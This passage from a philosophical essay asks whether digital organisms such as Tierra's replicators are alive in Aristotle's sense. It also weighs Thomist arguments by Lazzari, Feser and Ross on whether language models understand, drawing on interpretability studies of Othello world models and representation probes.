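With a suitable mix of bytes, replicators arise faster by pure chance than through interaction. But a replicator can spread only if programs interact. When Knierim and colleagues blocked programs from building up longer strings by repeated copying, replicators still appeared but did not take over. The 2024 experiment is still good evidence that replicators can arise without a designer, but weaker evidence that interaction is a special way of creating them.

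A replicator could be alive even if it arose by chance. Aristotle counted some creatures as animals although he believed they arose spontaneously, without parents.

People influence the outcome by choosing the programming language. In one of the languages that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tried, a single byte can copy itself into the neighbouring string because the language has an instruction for doing so. Replicators took over almost every run in that language within 1,000 rounds. In a language with only one, very general instruction, the shortest replicator they could write took 60 bytes, and none arose by itself. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that in the cellular automata of von Neumann and Langton, the rules are comparatively simple and general, and the replicator's own arrangement contains the means of construction. For the one-byte replicator, the language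 supplies nearly all of those means.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues identify life with the rise and takeover of self-replicating programs. This is a useful sign that a soup of programs has changed, but it seems too broad as a definition of life, because a soup in which one byte had copied itself everywhere would count as alive.

### The lowest power of soul

Aristotle requires more of a living thing. In the second book of *On the Soul* (*De Anima*), he describes a power to reproduce and use food, which plants and animals share and on which all other powers of mortal living things depend. He calls producing another like itself the most natural act of a living thing, because the individual dies and the continuation of its kind is as close as it can come to lasting for ever.

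Digital organisms do something like this by following their own instructions. They fit Aristotle's account of food less well. He held that food keeps the individual in existence. The body takes food in and turns it into more of itself, and a living thing that cannot feed dies.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues represent the copying of a program as a reaction in which a replicator meets "food" and two replicators result. But the string they call food does not nourish the replicator. The replicator overwrites the string's contents with a copy of itself, so in Aristotle's terms it reproduces without nutrition.

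Aristotle also rejects the idea that fire explains growth, although fire seems to feed itself and spread. He says a fire grows for as long as it has fuel, whereas a living thing's soul sets a limit and proportion to its size. A replicator that spreads until it fills the soup is like fire in this respect, but unlike fire it has a definite organization, which its copies share. So Aristotle's argument counts against treating the ability to spread as enough for life, but leaves open whether some digital organism could have more than that ability.

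### Does life require metabolism?

The British philosopher Margaret Boden made a modern version of this demand in 1999. She argued that life requires metabolism and distinguished three senses of the word:

- In the weakest sense, a thing metabolizes if it depends on energy. A program on a running computer passes this test, but so does a lamp.
- In a stronger sense, it must have its own supply of energy and use it to power what it does. A program does not, though a robot with a battery might.
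- In the full sense, it must use and budget energy to build and maintain its own body. This excludes programs and also robots that are not biochemical.

Boden took the full sense to be the one that matters for life, so she concluded that a purely virtual creature can't be alive.

Functionalists reply that a thing is alive because of how its parts work together, whatever they are made of. If a body could exchange its molecules for other parts that did the same jobs, it would go on living. On this view, Tierra has its own counterparts of energy and matter. Ray compares processor time to energy and memory to space, and his creatures evolve to use less processor time for each copy.

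A common objection to calling digital organisms alive is that a simulated furnace is not hot, as the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad has put it. A functionalist can reply that some simulations are the real thing, since a simulated calculator gives real answers. (If Searle is right about computation, even those answers depend on an observer.) Copying in Tierra is more like calculation than heat, because a pattern of charges in one part of a memory chip really causes a matching pattern in another, so Tierra's creatures can really reproduce. But taking in energy and matter to build a body is more like heating a room. Nothing in Tierra does this, so the creatures only imitate feeding. Ray (1994), in *Digital Evolution as a Complex System*, says that his medium is "logical/informational" and not physical or chemical.

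Functionalists can still define life without requiring feeding, as Ray does. They would then have to explain what holds an individual organism together. Olson suggests that metabolism unites a bacterium's atoms into one thing, and that an electronic process of similar complexity could perhaps unite some of the metal and silicon in a computer. He calls this bold but not obviously absurd. Tierra's creatures, however, do not gather or hold together any part of the computer, and the chips would be just as intact if the soup were empty.

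### Who maintains a digital organism?

Ray describes the memory, processor and operating system as the digital organisms' lifeless environment. This is a fair answer to the objection that they depend on a computer, since an olive tree also depends on soil and sunlight that it did not make. But the tree does more of the work of keeping itself alive than the digital organisms do.

| Task | Olive tree | Creature in Tierra |
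|---|---|---|
| Copying its organization | The tree forms seeds | The creature's instructions copy it |
| Getting energy | The leaves turn light into sugar | The operating system gives each creature a turn on the processor |
| Providing a body for the offspring | The seedling builds one from water, air and soil | The operating system assigns memory that already exists |
| Keeping intruders out | The tree grows bark | The operating system stops other creatures from writing there |
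| Repairing damage | The tree heals and replaces parts | The ancestor has no means of repair |

Even the creature's processor is software that Ray wrote. The line between organism and environment is also uncertain, because *Ontology for the Avida digital evolution platform* counts the simulated processor as part of each Avida organism. If the processor is part of the organism, then the organism does more, but it still cannot repair or replace its processor.

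These programs do not repair themselves, and Ray says that random bit flips will eventually kill any creature. Two of his communities died out after their programs had grown about ten times longer while the mutation rate stayed the same. He suggests that the programs had too many errors to breed true. In Avida, EQU lasted once it had evolved, and Lenski and colleagues attribute this to selection, which eliminated defective mutants. The population keeps the ability by replacing its members, not because any member repairs itself.

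A programmer could write a digital organism that carried a spare copy of its code and used it to correct flipped bits. That would be a real step towards self-maintenance. Boden would object that the organism still had no body to maintain. A Thomist would add that the silicon remains silicon, so the organization is still an accidental form.

On this evidence, I don't think the digital organisms in these experiments are alive in Aristotle's sense, but they are also poor examples of artifacts. Ray made Tierra and its ancestor, but he had no pattern in mind for the 45-instruction parasite, and it could spread without serving any purpose of his. A thing can fall between the two classes, as a swallow's nest does.

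### Why trained networks are a different case

A Tierra creature passes on its own organization each time it divides, but a trained network does not copy itself by doing its ordinary work. A company's software copies the weights, and people decide which models to keep. Models compete for customers, but so do artifacts such as cars. Even a model that helps to train its successor does not pass on its own organization.

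Digital organisms therefore give little support to the view that networks are grown, whether or not the organisms are alive. If copying and evolving are enough for life, digital organisms are alive and networks are not. If life requires something more, even programs that arose from random code lack it, although people specified less about them than engineers specify about a network. Either way, the fact that nobody wrote a network's weights does not show that it is alive.

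This does not make a network an artifact or prove that no program could have an inner source of change. Most artificial life researchers were not trying to build an organism that feeds and repairs itself in Boden's full sense, so we can learn little from their experiments about whether one is possible.

The parasites do give a clearer idea of what it might look like for a program to have its own ends. They lack some instructions, which helps explain why there are so many of them, regardless of what Ray wanted. Someone who thinks a network has its own ends could look for a similar feature, one that lasts because it helps the network persist or spread. Gradient training would not normally produce one, because it keeps whatever lowers an error that people chose to measure, whether or not this benefits the network.

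## Do language models know, or only store what people meant?

Much of what lowers a language model's error looks like knowledge. A model can name the capital of Texas, check a proof and explain why bread rises. In June 2022 the Washington Post published an interview with Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who said the company's chatbot LaMDA had a soul. Edmund Lazzari (2024) asks in *AI/ML Chatbots’ Souls, or Transformers* whether a follower of Aquinas would have to agree with Lemoine.

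The answer matters because of Aquinas's argument about the human soul. Someone who understands what a cat is has grasped something that holds for every cat and is not itself a physical thing. Aquinas infers that neither the power to grasp it nor the soul that has this power is physical. Thomists hold that no rearrangement of matter could produce such a soul and that God creates each one directly. On this view, a trained network that understood what cats are would have a power no engineer could have given it, so it could not be a mere artifact. Finding that the network understands nothing would not show that it is an artifact, since corn understands nothing and is still a natural thing.

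The word "know" also has a weaker sense. Lyceum Institute's *Consensus on AI*, a Thomist white paper, points out that someone can know the feeling of riding in a car without knowing how a car works. Knowledge of how a car works is general, because the same principles apply to a Toyota and a Ford. Thomists deny that language models have this general kind of knowledge.

### Books, slide rules and signatures

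A Thomist can say that a language model doesn't know anything, just as a cookbook contains instructions for making bread but doesn't know how to bake. The cookbook's ink marks mean something only because writers and readers use them as signs. On this view, training turns text that people wrote into numbers, a program uses the numbers to produce more text, and the meaning comes from the people who wrote the original text and those who read the output. The philosopher Gyula Klima, whom Lazzari quotes, holds that if Aquinas is right, the information in any computer is only "secondarily universal", meaning that it applies to cats in general, for example, only because human concepts do.

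Feser uses a similar comparison in his February 2026 reply to a Nature article that claims AI already has human-level intelligence. On a printed page, the letters of the word "love" usually express the concept of love, so an algorithm that responds only to the letters can produce text like that of someone who has the concept. But the same letters are sometimes used for something else, and people can write about love without using the word. Feser thinks that programs make mistakes in such cases because they do not understand the text they produce, and that more data would only make the simulation more convincing.

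Feser also objects to the authors' definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. In his view, this is like defining gold as a yellow metal, which would let a miner pass off pyrite as gold. He defines intelligence as the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another. Mathematics and science follow from this ability but do not constitute it, and immaturity or brain damage can prevent them from appearing.

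Feser is right that we can't learn what intelligence is from a list of completed tasks. His example of the printed word is less convincing, because a language model's internal activity is not tied to particular letters. In Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, the pattern for "spider" appeared inside a model although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. Feser can reply that this pattern is just another physical state. But a brain cell also responds only to the physical properties of the signals it receives. To show that people understand and computers don't, he needs a further argument that human thinking is more than what brain cells do.

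A more obvious weakness of the comparison with a book is that a book does not answer new questions. Catholic Insight's *What Have We Even Been Doing This Whole Time?* (2026) makes this point by contrasting ChatGPT with Microsoft Word. When someone types a poem in Word, the person writes the poem and the program turns keystrokes into text, whereas no person writes the answers ChatGPT gives.

A slide rule is a closer comparison. It can give products that nobody wrote down, but its positions stand for numbers only because people marked the scales that way. So a thing can produce new answers even though all its meaning comes from people. However, the slide rule's makers knew how it multiplies, whereas Nanda and colleagues had to discover how their network added.

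The Catholic Insight article gives a different argument that AI only imitates. A perfect forgery of the baseball player Pete Rose's signature is still not his signature, whatever an examination of the ink shows. But a signature is genuine because of who wrote it, and most abilities don't depend on their origin in this way. A perfect copy of a key, for example, opens the lock as well as the original does. The forgery example shows that a perfect imitation can still be an imitation, but not whether understanding is more like a signature or more like opening a lock.

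### Lazzari's argument for a chatbot's soul

Lazzari first makes the best Thomist case he can for Lemoine's claim. It relies on predication, the attribution of a general quality to a particular thing, as in "the book is blue". Some recent Thomists treat predication as the clearest sign that humans know universals.

1. Anything that predicates in grammatical language knows universals.
2. Anything that knows universals has an immaterial power of knowing.
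3. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and LaMDA predicate in grammatical language.
4. Such chatbots therefore have an immaterial power of knowing.

Klima would object that a computer works in a material medium. Lazzari replies, on behalf of the argument, that human speech also involves a great deal of electrical activity in the brain, yet Thomists do not conclude from this that human beings lack an immaterial intellect. A defender could add Stump's view that a new power that is more than the sum of lower powers indicates a new substantial form.

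Lazzari then rejects the third premise, drawing on the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. They distinguish the form of language, such as marks or sounds, from its meaning, which connects an expression with what a speaker intends to communicate. That intention lies outside language. In their thought experiment, someone trains a model on English text and a large set of photographs, with nothing to connect the two. A tester then shows it a picture of several dogs and asks how many are jumping. The model cannot answer, and more text would not help.

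Aquinas also thinks that knowledge depends on something outside language. People encounter particular cats and abstract from them what it is to be a cat. The philosopher Robert Sokolowski, on whom Lazzari draws, describes how a person sees a book, attends to its colour, and then takes the colour as belonging to the book. "The book is blue" expresses this judgement. A chatbot trained only on text has seen neither books nor blue, so Lazzari thinks it isn't attributing anything to anything when it produces that sentence. He thinks a tourist who recites a memorized phrase isn't predicating in the foreign language either, and neither is a toddler who keeps repeating "yes" to get food.

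This also undermines the first premise. If people know universals by abstracting them from things, grammatical speech is a sign of that knowledge only if the speaker has done the abstracting. Even perfect grammar would therefore not show that a chatbot knows any universals.

The case against the third premise depends heavily on models learning from text alone, and many no longer do. *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), for example, examines models that process pictures as well as words. A model trained on captioned photographs has the connection that Bender and Koller left out of their thought experiment.

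Lazzari's second defence is that a chatbot only calculates correlations between parts of its data and never grasps anything as a whole. He is answering a comparison with angels, who according to Aquinas receive their knowledge from God without abstracting it from things. Programmers might similarly give a chatbot knowledge through its training data. Lazzari's answer would cover photographs too, but it is a claim about what goes on inside the model, and a description of the training procedure isn't enough to establish it. He concludes only that the language chatbots produce isn't evidence that they have immaterial souls, and he doesn't claim to have shown what abstraction would look like in a non-human intelligence.

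### Do models represent the world or only speech?

The philosopher Michael Pakaluk (2026) made a related claim in *Contradictions in Natural and in Artificial Intelligence*, a talk he gave on 11 June to the Pontifical Academy of St. Thomas Aquinas in Rome. He said that AI models what people say, and doesn't know the world by constructing a model of it, as people do.

Pakaluk writes mainly about how people respond to their own contradictions. Plato describes Thrasymachus turning red when Socrates refutes him, and someone who finds a contradiction in a deeply held belief may spend years working out what to think instead. An AI system can assert a contradiction if a user asks for one, but according to Pakaluk it feels no shame and has no life that the contradiction could spoil. He traces the difference to an older idea of understanding, in which understanding a thing means becoming one with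 it. A logic teacher will also state a contradiction on request, but she would be troubled to find that she believed one.

He adds that AI has no natural end and that its makers have given it only the end of predicting the next token, not truth. This describes pretraining well, but in reward training developers reward correct solutions to mathematics problems, and so impose something close to truth as an end. As most Thomists would expect, that end still belongs to the developers.

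Researchers can test the contrast between speech and the world in the board game Othello, where both are small. Two players place black and white discs on 64 squares and turn over the discs they trap. The list of moves is the "speech", and the position on the board is the "world". *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a network that learned to predict the next move from such lists without receiving a picture of the board. Its predictions were legal moves nearly every time.

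The researchers tested whether the network kept track of the position by using a probe, a separate program that tries to read information from a network's internal activity. The probe identified the contents of the squares with high accuracy. The researchers then altered the network's activity to correspond to a different position, and the network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board.

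In these tests, simple probes that only weight and add numbers did badly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the first researchers had been looking for the wrong categories. The network classifies squares mainly as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player to move, rather than as black, white or empty. This suits a network that has to predict both players' moves. With these categories, simple probes worked. The later researchers had up to 3.5 million games available to train each probe and tested it on 1,000 others. They also tried a probe on a network with random weights, to check that the probe's success depended on what the trained network had learned. According to *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), a simple probe succeeded even on a single-layer network.

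*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains the result with a story. During a game, you hear calls that nearly always name a legal next move. You then find two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that shows the exact position. You would conclude that whatever is making the calls is tracking the board.

A network can therefore learn to represent what a kind of speech is about in order to predict the speech, so Pakaluk's two descriptions don't exclude each other. But Othello is an unusually favourable case, because the list of moves completely determines the position, while what people write about cats determines much less about cats. Othello records also contain no mistakes about the board, at least if all the moves are legal, whereas human writing contains many mistakes about the world.

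### Readable and used

A probe alone cannot show that a network uses the information the probe finds. A library can contain the information needed to compile an index without having one. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reviews two precautions. Since a probe may succeed by memorizing individual words, researchers can give each word a random label and see how well the probe learns those labels. They can also remove the information from the network's activity and measure whether the network's performance changes.

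Recent work suggests that the second precaution matters. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) reports that internal representations become readable before they affect the model's output. Something similar can happen within a single prompt. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) describes a 2025 finding that, once a prompt is long enough, models suddenly reorganize their representations to fit the situation it describes. Lepori and colleagues argued in 2026 that models may be unable to use these representations for later predictions, but *Few-Shot Demonstrations* claims that a few worked examples lead models to use them.

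The best evidence about commercial models comes from experiments at Anthropic in which researchers changed the models' representations. When they replaced the representation of Texas with that of California, for example, the model named a different capital. So these models use some of their representations of things like states and animals, although such swaps often failed and nobody knows how much of a model works this way.

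A printed atlas does not behave like this. If someone replaces "Texas" with "California" on one page, the capital on the next page stays the same. The comparison with a book therefore misdescribes how a model works. A Thomist can still use it to make a point about where meaning comes from, but that point needs a separate argument.

### Ross on adding and only seeming to add

James Ross makes an argument of this kind in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (1992). He was an American philosopher in Aquinas's tradition, but he argued from premises he thought any modern philosopher should accept.

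Ross argues that if you really square 4, and don't just happen to write down 16, you are doing something that would give the square of any other number, unless you made a mistake. Your thought has the definite form *N* × *N* in this one case, even if you never square anything again. Producing the right answers is not enough. Ross imagines that a device fetches each sum in a sealed envelope and hands it over unopened. The device would give the same answers as someone who adds, but it would not be adding.

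Ross argues that no physical process has a form as definite as addition. His main example is Kripke's "quus", an operation that gives the same result as "plus" when both numbers are below 57, or any higher limit we choose, and otherwise gives 5. Everything an adding machine ever does can therefore fit both operations. Kripke used the example to question whether any fact determines which operation is being used. Ross concludes instead that the machine performs neither, because really adding excludes doing anything incompatible with adding. "The machine adds the way puppets walk," he writes. Since people do add, he argues, their thinking cannot be a wholly physical process, though it may need a physical medium such as speech.

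Ross rejects the view that people, too, only approximate addition. If we never reason in a definitely valid form, he argues, none of our arguments is valid, including the argument for this view. And to deny that we add, we must have a definite idea of adding, which is the kind of thought we would lack if the view were true.

In *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, Feser (2013) defends the argument against several critics. Robert Pasnau accused Aquinas of confusing a thought's content with the thought itself, as if thinking about a red car made the thought red. Feser replies that the thought shares the relevant property with its object, since the idea of a circle applies to every circle, just as circularity does. Brian Leftow suggested that a person's physical surroundings might determine what the brain alone does not. Feser answers that a brain together with its surroundings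 is like a larger machine, and we can still ask whether its next output is a sum or a malfunction.

Peter Dillard objects in *Two Unsuccessful Arguments for Immaterialism* that Aristotelians seem committed to determinate physical processes, since they believe that a match has a definite tendency to produce flame. Feser replies that forms in matter only approximate the ideal functions an intellect abstracts from them, just as no drawn circle is perfectly round.

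This reply is hard to reconcile with Feser's appeal to natural ends. If a seedling's end can settle what the seedling is supposed to do, an animal's end might also settle whether its brain is supposed to add. Feser could say that ends settle this only roughly, never as exactly as arithmetic requires. He would then have to explain why that isn't enough for the adding people actually do, since they make a fair number of mistakes.

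Ross's claim that denying his argument is self-defeating is also open to question. Perhaps physical facts determine which operation a person performs, even though nobody could work it out from a description of those facts. A materialist who says this can agree that people really add and have a definite idea of adding, and reject only the claim that no physical process is definite enough. Ross would ask how physical facts determine the operation, but he doesn't explain how being immaterial makes a thought definite either.

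A language model can explain "plus" and "quus", give examples of each and point out where they diverge. According to Ross, it only simulates defining them, so a correct definition is not enough to show that someone has a definite thought. When he says that people really define addition, he must therefore be relying on each person's certainty about their own thinking. That certainty may be a good reason to believe that we add, but it is a poorer guide to what adding consists of.

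Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't favour the Thomist account of networks over the "grown" view. It would show that no wholly physical thing understands, whether it is natural, like a dog or an olive tree, or made, like a bed.

### From representing to having a substantial form

The easiest point for a Thomist to concede is that a model represents something. Brower and Brower-Toland, in an essay on Aquinas, define a representation as something with properties that make it of or about an object. Feser denies that this "aboutness" is an obstacle for Aristotelians to explaining the mind physically, though many modern philosophers have treated it as the main one. A match is directed towards flame and a dog's desire towards its food, and both are entirely material. A Thomist could accept on similar grounds that the Othello network represents a board. Nobody chose "mine" and "yours" as the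 network's categories, and its moves depended on them before anyone knew what they were. This counts against the objection, which someone who agrees with Searle might make, that the network's activity is about a board only for the researchers who read it.

Understanding requires concepts, which Feser distinguishes from mental images. An image of a circle has a particular size, while the concept applies to every circle. Nobody can picture the difference between five million trees and one fewer, but anyone who can count understands it. The patterns inside a language model are general in at least one way, since Gurnee and colleagues could change a model's answers to several different questions about a country by swapping one pattern for another. Feser would say that a pattern used for many purposes is still one particular physical thing, just as a ring of active brain cells would be one particular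 ring. If that is the reason for denying that models have concepts, no experiment on a model could count against the denial, which then depends entirely on arguments like Ross's.

An example Feser takes from John Haldane suggests what Klima's "secondarily universal" might mean in practice. "Triangular" and "trilateral" are different concepts, but every triangle has three sides and every three-sided figure has three angles, so the same shapes would cause anyone to think of both. A language model could learn to use the two words differently, because people use one to write about angles and the other to write about sides. It would then mark a distinction that it couldn't have learned from shapes and that it owed to people who already understood it. But children also learn many distinctions from other people's speech, and Thomists don't think this prevents them from understanding.

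Representing something would not give a network a substantial form. An olive tree has a substantial form without representing anything, and a dog has one because it is a living animal. The Othello network's representation of the board follows from its weights and the moves it receives, and an engineer can edit that representation without making or destroying a substance.

Feser (2017) explains that a human being is a single substance with both bodily and non-bodily activities, and that the intellect ordinarily needs sensation and imagination. A Thomist who became convinced that something in a data centre understood would therefore have to find one substance there that understands, and would face Olson's difficulty in choosing between the hardware, the program and the electrical events. Lazzari mentions the possibility that God might create an immaterial power in a chatbot, which Klima dismisses.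 In that case engineers would have made the machine, but neither their art nor gradient training would have produced its understanding.
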